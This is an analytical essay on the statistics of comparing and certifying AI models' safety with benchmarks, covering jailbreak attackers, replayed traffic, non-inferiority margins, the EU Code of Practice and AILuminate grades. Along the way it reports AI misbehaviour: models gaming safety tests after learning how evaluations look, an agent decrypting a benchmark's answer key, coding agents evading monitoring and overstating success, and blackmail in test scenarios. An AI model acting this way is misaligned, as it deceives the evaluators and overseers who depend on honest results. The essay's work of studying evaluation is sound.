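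Training on items similar to those in the test may have changed one published ranking. The guardrail BabelGuard-7B lost its lead on one test set when its developers left out training examples from the same source. That version also had less training data overall, so the lack of similar examples may not explain the whole change.

Private prompts offer some protection, because if an AI model does much better on public prompts than on private ones of the same kind, the evaluator has reason to suspect that it trained on the public set. But a model can also learn what safety tests look like in general. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on artificial documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they were in a test. Keeping the prompts private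 would not prevent this, because the model does not need to see them beforehand.

An agent with internet access may also look for the answers during the test. The same paper cites a report that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on 2 of 1,266 problems and tried on 16 others. Two problems can change the score by at most 0.16 percentage points, so this hardly affected the result, but the effect could grow as agents become more capable.

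### Attackers who look for the weakest point

A benchmark gives every AI model the same list of prompts, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. One test in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models 50 forbidden requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompt templates designed to get round a model's refusals. With one well-known role-play template, 11 models refused every request. No model had a perfect score when averaged over that template and two other published ones, so all 11 had some weakness to at least one of the other two.

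If the 50 requests were independent, a perfect record would show with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate for requests in that template was below about 6%. It would not show the rate for other templates. Testing more requests in the same template would narrow the interval but would not help predict what an attacker could achieve.

An attacker who can choose among attacks can also reverse a ranking based on average success rates, even if the benchmark measures every listed attack perfectly. Suppose three attack templates succeed against A on 1%, 1% and 40% of requests, and each succeeds against B on 15%. A's average is 14% and B's is 15%, so A looks slightly safer. But an attacker who finds the best template for each model succeeds 40% of the time against A and only 15% against B.

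Evaluators can instead spend the same time and budget searching each AI model for weaknesses, then compare the strongest attacks they find. This is closer to the real threat, but the result depends on the attackers' skill. If a search fails, a better attacker might still succeed, and a standard error calculated from the failed attempts can't account for that possibility.

### Whether safety scores measure capability

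Some safety scores partly reflect how capable an AI model is. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Suppose model G refuses half the tasks and completes the rest, while model H refuses none but completes only 40% of each. G's safety score is 0.50 and H's is 0.60. H is less harmful at present, but better tools could make it more dangerous than G.

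Wang and colleagues investigated this by running three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 AI models and comparing the scores with those on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it completes harmful tasks. The table shows four of the models. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

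| AI model | R-Judge, share of harmless records recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst score for recognising harmless records. Wang and colleagues note that such disagreement doesn't invalidate any of the benchmarks, because they measure different behaviour. But a buyer who used one of them as a general measure of safety could easily choose the wrong model for another purpose.

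How closely a safety score tracks capability depends on the score. For R-Judge, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when harmful and harmless records counted equally, but only 0.16 for harmless records alone. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.) In fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. The correlation between knowledge and safety was −0.44 among 21 models, but only −0.16 among 40. These scores therefore do not simply measure general knowledge, but the comparison leaves out skills such as planning and tool use.

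### Benchmarks compared with real traffic

Real use differs from most benchmarks in how often each kind of request occurs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the frequency of each category in real conversations. An AI model that refused 90% of requests in each of two categories, sexual content and violence or extremism, would produce roughly ten times as much harmful material in one as in the other. The same weighting can change a ranking. Of the two Apertus models discussed earlier, the smaller one did worse on misinformation and better on cybercrime. At their published rates, the larger one would give fewer unsafe responses across these two categories if misinformation requests were more than about 1.2 times as common as cybercrime requests.

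The software around an AI model can also change its safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared direct prompts with scaffolds, software that passes a task to the model in one or more steps. In its main example, running the benchmark through a scaffold caused one additional failure in every 14 cases, or about 7 points. That is much larger than the gap between A and B, but it would reverse their order only if A lost at least 2 points more than B. A buyer can check for a reversal by testing both models in the software they plan to use.

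Records of real use avoid these problems but are a poor basis for comparing models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 coding sessions. In a public collection, agents seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. In the research organisation Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Zhang warns against comparing AI models on these data, because each model was used in a different, non-random set of sessions. If cautious users prefer A, that alone could lower its rate.

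Researchers can give several models the same realistic requests by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and asked an unreleased model for the next reply. An AI grader measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies, and again in real traffic after the release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

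Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a fixed set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. They tested which method better predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model, which amounts to ranking two successive models. Among comparable cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 and the fixed prompts in 7 of 13.

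The fixed prompts were right in 7 of 13 cases, about what random guessing would achieve, but the sample is small. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the fixed prompts' accuracy would run from about 25% to 81%. McNemar's exact test between the two methods gives a two-sided p-value of either 0.06 or 0.13, depending on whether the fixed prompts were right in the one case that replay got wrong. The result is a serious reason to doubt rankings of successive models based on difficult prompts, but it doesn't prove that such prompts are useless. The prompts were also chosen because they were difficult for earlier models, and this kind of selection can distort rankings.

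Replay also made large errors, the biggest of them on "calculator hacking", in which an AI model superficially uses web search as if it were a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product. If a rival model had a true rate of 10 per 100,000, replay would have put the two in the wrong order. The same grader scored the replayed and the real conversations, so any bias it had could affect both and go unnoticed.

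### Whether rankings carry over when rates do not

A benchmark might misstate how often AI models misbehave in real use and still usually show which model is safer. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, they ranked the models once by their rates on WildChat and once by their rates in real traffic.

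The average rank correlation was 0.57, which would mean that roughly seven in ten pairs of models were in the same order. That is clearly better than chance, especially given the age of the conversations, but three wrong pairs in ten would be far too many to certify that one model is safer than another. The method's errors in predicting rates were also about 37 times as large on the six categories most relevant to agents as on the others, which is unsurprising because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

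Agreement was much closer in a second comparison. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge the replies of 15 models from four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 pairs of these models were in the same order. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only 5 of the 105 pairs among all 15 models.

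This agreement is good evidence that a ranking can stay the same when the prompts and judge change greatly, but weaker evidence about real use, because both rankings come from tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failures, such as invented facts or misplaced refusals, may account for much of both scores. If so, the agreement would show little about rare and serious failures. The 11 models also probably differ more from one another than successive versions of one model do, which makes them easier to rank.

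Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with safety under the three jailbreak templates. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because the AI models came from only eight developers. Neither of the other two benchmarks showed a significant relationship with jailbreak safety. Rankings seem to carry over best between tests of the same kind of behaviour.

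Correlations between rankings can also mislead when there are few models. Wang and colleagues initially found that models which did well on AgentHarm did badly at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. In random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter of the correlations were at least 0.5 in absolute value.

### A safety judgement that rests on other evidence

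Some safety judgements barely depend on comparing benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its AI models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that monitoring and other safeguards should prevent much of the harm if some misalignment has gone unnoticed. An assessment of the models' alignment is one of four arguments for just one of these claims, and the report lists among its limitations that the models may recognise tests without this being detected.

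In October, METR reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not have the wider access to information that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could do little to check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but METR says there were no redactions and its conclusions did not change.

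A model with fewer unsafe responses can be more dangerous when the case for safety depends on limited capability, as Anthropic's claim about covert abilities does. Model A could be better than model B at refusing harmful requests and also better at hiding its actions from monitors. Claims of limited capability also become harder to support as models become more capable, even if the score on a fixed list of prompts stays the same.

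## What a safety certificate would have to show

Anthropic's risk report combines many kinds of evidence to assess how much danger its AI models pose. A safety certificate is a narrower claim, which a benchmark comparison can in principle support if the evaluator specifies the claim before the test.

### Decisions to make before the test

For a buyer who wants to know whether A is safer than B, the decisions might look like this.

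| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Population of uses | Single requests in English, drawn at random from the buyer's own records |
| Measure of harm | Share of responses that trained people judge to break a written standard |
| Margin | A's share is at least 1 percentage point lower than B's |
| Error rate | At most a 5% chance of certifying A if its true lead is 1 point or less |
| Analysis | One response from each AI model to 3,100 requests, and a one-sided 95% limit for the difference |

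If A's true lead is 2.0 points and the AI models disagree as often as in the 400-item example, a test needs 3,100 independent requests, far more than the original 400, for about an 80% chance of establishing the 1-point margin.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, partly because the definition limits the claims the results can support. Evaluators should also specify their analysis in advance. For A and B, the normal approximation gave a p-value of 0.036 and the exact test gave 0.058. An evaluator who ran both and reported the more favourable result would have a higher error rate than the stated 5%.

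A certificate also needs a version number and an expiry date. MLCommons recommends both in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the international body that monitors the financial system. It argues that assurance should cover a defined context, a defined set of permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around the system, rather than make an unlimited claim that the system is "safe".

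### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Clinical researchers have standard names for three claims that people often confuse. Let $\Delta$ be B's unsafe rate minus A's, so a positive value favours A, and let $m$ be the margin. The normal approximation gives a 90% interval for $\Delta$ of 0.2 to 3.8 points. A 90% interval is appropriate because it allows a 5% error at each end.

| Claim about A | Meaning | What the interval must show | Result with a margin of 1 point |
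|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | $\Delta>m$ | Lower limit above $m$ | Not established |
| Non-inferiority | $\Delta>-m$ | Lower limit above $-m$ | Established |
| Equivalence | $-m<\Delta<m$ | Both limits between $-m$ and $m$ | Not established |

The data therefore support the claim that A is at most 1 point worse than B, but not the claim that A is at least 1 point better. Superiority claims often use a margin of zero, meaning that A is better by any amount.

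The margin has to be small compared with the unsafe rates. With a margin of 4 points, A and B would count as equivalent, even though B gave 50% more unsafe responses.

A finding of "no significant difference" establishes none of these claims. Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether agents attempted fewer forbidden actions when software blocked such actions. None of the six AI models showed a significant change, and the largest change was 4.5 points. But with about 252 runs per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 10 to 13 points. They therefore say that they detected no deterrent effect, but that a smaller one remains possible. If the true rate were 30% in both groups, a study would need about 1,440 independent runs per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 5 points.

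A regulator who accepted "no significant difference" as proof of equal safety would encourage developers to use small tests. Suppose a new AI model is unsafe on 12% of requests and the old one on 4%. With only 20 items, the exact one-sided test would miss the difference about 96% of the time, and the new model would pass. A non-inferiority test encourages developers to use larger tests, because a small one produces an interval too wide to exclude the margin.

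### Choosing the error rate

LOO software reports the probability that one statistical model predicts better than another, but Sivula and colleagues recommend no fixed threshold for it. This is reasonable, because the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let $p$ be the probability that A meets the margin, $L$ the cost of certifying A wrongly, and $G$ the cost of refusing a certificate that A deserves. Certifying has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$ and refusing has an expected cost of $pG$, so certifying is the better choice if

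$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

A probability threshold of 95% is right if a false certificate is 19 times as harmful as a missed one. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold should be 99%. The probability must also be well calibrated, and the theorems and simulations showed that it often isn't for similar statistical models.

Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI developers' charts commonly use error bars of one standard error, often without labeling them. These bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time. If a buyer treated the bottom of such a bar as a safe lower limit, the true value would fall below it about 16% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the bottom of a 95% interval.

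### Is an elpd difference below 4 too small to matter?

The rule of 4 came from work on predictive accuracy, so it may not give a suitable margin for safety. Sivula and colleagues write that when two statistical models make similar predictions, "we can use either model for prediction", but concluding that either model is acceptable can be badly wrong when the concern is safety.

Suppose a developer improves an AI model so that its unsafe rate falls from 1% to 0.1% on every item. The log score for a safe response rises by

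$$\log 0.999-\log 0.99\approx 0.009$$

per item. The expected elpd difference therefore stays below 4 on any benchmark with fewer than about 440 items. Yet over a million similar requests, the new version would give 1,000 unsafe answers instead of 10,000.

When unsafe responses are rare, an elpd difference of 4 corresponds to about four fewer unsafe responses on a benchmark of any size. That is a gap of 0.9 percentage points on 440 items but only 0.03 points on 12,000. The same reduction in the rate of unsafe responses would count as small on one benchmark and large on another, so the threshold can't represent how much harm a buyer will accept.

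The rule makes more sense for its original purpose, comparing statistical models. A gain of 0.009 per observation means that the better model gives about 0.9% more probability to what happens, which hardly matters to someone who needs forecasts. The log score doesn't account for how many people will use an AI model or how much harm an unsafe answer does. Vehtari recommends the threshold of 4 only when there is no score specific to the application, and a safety comparison has such a score, the number of unsafe responses.

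Even without the rule, 440 items would usually be too few to establish the improvement. If the two versions fail independently, the exact one-sided test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. The evaluator would then need to collect more data rather than conclude that either version is acceptable.

### How many items rare failures require

If an AI model's true unsafe rate is $u$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent items is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $u$ gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$.

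| Items without an unsafe response | 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

A perfect score on 400 items is therefore compatible with 7,500 unsafe answers per million requests.

Comparing two AI models with low unsafe rates requires even more items. Miller presents formulas for planning the size of an evaluation. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference, the usual approximation is

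$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[u_A(1-u_A)+u_B(1-u_B)]}{(u_B-u_A)^2},$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the true unsafe rates. This assumes that the items are independent and that a failure by one AI model says nothing about whether the other will fail on the same item.

| Unsafe rates | Items needed | Expected unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 830 | 1 and 8 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 3,700 | 18 and 37 |
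| 0.1% and 0.2% | 18,500 | 19 and 37 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 185,000 | 19 and 37 |

Detecting that one AI model fails half as often as another takes roughly 19 failures from the safer model and 37 from the other, whatever their failure rates. If both models failed a tenth as often, the test would therefore need to be ten times as large.

Fewer items are needed when the two AI models' failures overlap. If the less safe model fails on every request that the safer one fails on, about 6,700 items are enough to distinguish failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% with the exact test. More items are needed when the items are clustered.

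Showing non-inferiority doesn't take fewer test items. If both AI models have an unsafe rate of 0.2% and fail independently, it takes about 24,700 items to show that the new one is at most 0.1 percentage points worse. For failures that happen once in a million requests, even a test that found no failures would need about three million items to bring the 95% upper bound down to that rate. A certificate for such rare failures can't realistically rely on random sampling alone.

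### Picking the best of several AI models

These calculations assume that the evaluator chose the two AI models before seeing any results. If a developer tests ten equally safe versions and picks the one with the best score, that version will beat the average of all ten by about 1.5 standard errors through luck alone. With 400 items and an unsafe rate of 5%, the standard error of each version's rate is 1.1 points, so the lead averages about 1.7 points. If the versions' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the lead shrinks to about 1.2 points.

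If the developer then compares the winner with an equally safe rival, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the difference will be significant in the winner's favor about 25% of the time.

Statisticians call this selection-induced bias. Vehtari says it is small when an analyst chooses among a few statistical models but can be serious with many, as in a search through all possible sets of covariates. Nested cross-validation can estimate the bias but doesn't remove it. Vehtari also recommends a method by McLatchie and Vehtari (2024) that needs less computation. It uses order statistics, the mathematics of how large the largest of several random values tends to be, to estimate how much of the best statistical model's apparent advantage comes from the selection, and then corrects for it. McLatchie and Vehtari demonstrated the method on a moderate number of candidates and on forward search,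 in which an analyst adds one covariate at a time.

The same reasoning gives a quick check for frozen AI models. If the best of ten leads the average by less than about 1.5 standard errors, luck could easily explain the lead. For a certificate, it is better to choose the winner on one set of items and test it on another. The second set then has to be large enough by itself, which takes many items when failures are rare.

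### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator can also bias the result by choosing when to stop. Suppose two AI models are equally safe, and the evaluator runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each tenth of the planned items, stopping as soon as the result is significant. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. The evaluator can keep it at 5% by fixing the number of items in advance and testing only once, at the end, or by using a threshold of about 1% at each of the ten checks.

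Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes another approach, from the UK AI Security Institute. Its software, optstop, stops the test when the Bayesian interval for a score is narrow enough, whether or not the score is good. The examples use a 97% interval 5 percentage points wide. A fallback rule also stops the test when further data barely narrow the interval. Items must be exchangeable within each group, and the evaluator should present them in random order.

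Pilditch tested the software on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten responses per item. The software would have made 57% to 97% of the responses unnecessary. The scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. Changes of that size are usually tolerable in tests of ability and writing quality, which these were, but they would be far too large for comparing unsafe rates of 0.1% and 0.2%.

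Ending a test once the interval is narrow enough greatly reduces the temptation to stop at a convenient moment, but the width still depends on the results and is smallest when there are no failures. In a simple calculation that treats all unsafe rates as equally plausible beforehand, about 80 safe responses in a row make the 97% interval narrower than 5 points. An AI model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would produce such a run about 45% of the time.

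Pilditch anticipates part of this problem. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so that testing continues longer and has a better chance of finding rare successes. In the same simple calculation, the test would continue for a little over 400 items. But the safeguard applies only to scores near zero. If an evaluator records safe responses as 1 and unsafe ones as 0, a very safe AI model scores near 100% and the safeguard does not apply. Evaluators who use the software for safety should therefore count *unsafe* responses as successes and set a much lower width threshold.

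### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

Developers can already gain regulatory advantages by showing that one AI model is about as safe as another. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), defines a "similarly safe or safer model" for each systemic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The developer of such a model doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk. If the model qualifies generally, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report.

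*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of AI model at once. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one, it may be able to rely on the same demonstration for both.

The comparison is with a "safe reference model", which must either have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new AI model then has to meet three conditions:

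- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- There are no known differences, for example in abilities or safeguards, that would foreseeably increase the risk materially.

Lower scores are better here because the benchmarks measure capability. The second condition is essentially a non-inferiority test, but the Code gives no number for the margin, the error rate or the size of the benchmark. It does require developers to allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", and mentions sample size and statistical power as possible evidence of rigour.

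The missing numbers can decide whether an AI model passes. If a benchmark has 200 questions, both AI models answer about half correctly, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points. If "within a margin of error" means that the increase is not statistically significant, the new AI model could score 5.8 points higher and still pass. If it means that the developer must rule out an increase of more than 2 points, the new AI model would have to score at least 3.8 points lower to pass. The requirement for a wide safety margin fits the second reading better. Under that reading, an equally capable AI model would have an 80% chance of passing with about 3,900 questions.

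The third condition is weaker, because a developer who hasn't looked for a difference may not know of one. Two AI models with equal capability scores can respond very differently to harmful requests, and the Code doesn't require a statistical comparison of their unsafe responses for this status.

The Code seems to prevent one familiar problem with non-inferiority. If each model could be 1 point worse than its predecessor, the fifth successor could be 5 points worse than the original. Under the Code, a model that skipped parts of the full assessment apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

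### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate gives exact margins. Ghosh and colleagues designed its overall grade to help non-technical people with questions such as whether to buy a system. Every grade except the top one depends on how the system's share of violating responses compares with that of a reference.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
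| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

The reference is the worse score of the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, so that at least two such systems earn a grade of Good or better.

The grades have margins but no error rate. Ghosh and colleagues name the choice of prompts, variation in responses and mistakes by the AI judges as sources of uncertainty. They consider the judges' mistakes the largest, and acknowledge that the resulting error band can span several grades. MLCommons also warns of "significant uncertainty" on its public results page, but gives each of the 15 systems listed there a grade without an interval.

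The random choice of prompts can be enough to change a grade. Suppose the reference has 240 violations in 12,000 responses and another system has 340. The ratio is 1.42, which earns a grade of Good. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 1.7, so the true grade could be Fair. AILuminate also grades each hazard separately. With 1,000 prompts for one hazard and counts of 20 and 28, the interval would run from 0.8 to 2.5.

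On AILuminate's 12,000 private prompts, a system can give 12 violating responses and still be rated Excellent. A system with a true violation rate of 0.15% would give 12 or fewer about 9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1%, a system would have to give no more than 6.

Judge error matters more for the top grade, Excellent, than for the relative grades. The judges tend to flag too many safe responses, but Ghosh and colleagues note that this affects the relative grades less because the same judges score the reference system. The threshold for Excellent doesn't depend on the reference system, so nothing offsets the false flags. If the judges wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe system would have about 12 apparent violations and could easily miss the grade.

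In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced plans for a risk label for decision-makers and non-specialists. The announcement gives no margin or error rate. A label that included the interval for the ratio, the system version and an expiry date would come much closer to a certificate.

### Guidance from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute

Official guidance on evaluation statistics treats uncertainty more rigorously than these rules do, but it leaves the evaluator to choose the margin. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* says there is no single formula for measuring AI performance, and asks evaluators to state which population they mean and what their analysis assumes. It favours generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that give each question its own difficulty. In tests with 22 AI models, these gave narrower intervals than simpler methods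 for performance on the wider population of similar questions, but they required extra assumptions.

The regressions can also help evaluators decide whether to spend their budget on new questions or repeated attempts. The AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. Performance on questions about simple tables varied more from question to question, so an evaluator would gain relatively more from adding new ones. Performance on questions about logical validity varied more between attempts at the same question, so repeated attempts would help relatively more.

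The UK AI Security Institute takes a similar approach in HiBayES and optstop. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST invited comments on draft voluntary practices, with a section on analysing and reporting results.

The guide from the International Network, whose members include the UK and the US, recommends calculating statistical power and checking automated scores against human judgements. But it mainly covers tests of capability. It excludes tests of whether AI models refuse harmful requests and how they tend to behave, as well as the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who wants to certify one AI model as safer has to use other sources to justify the margin.
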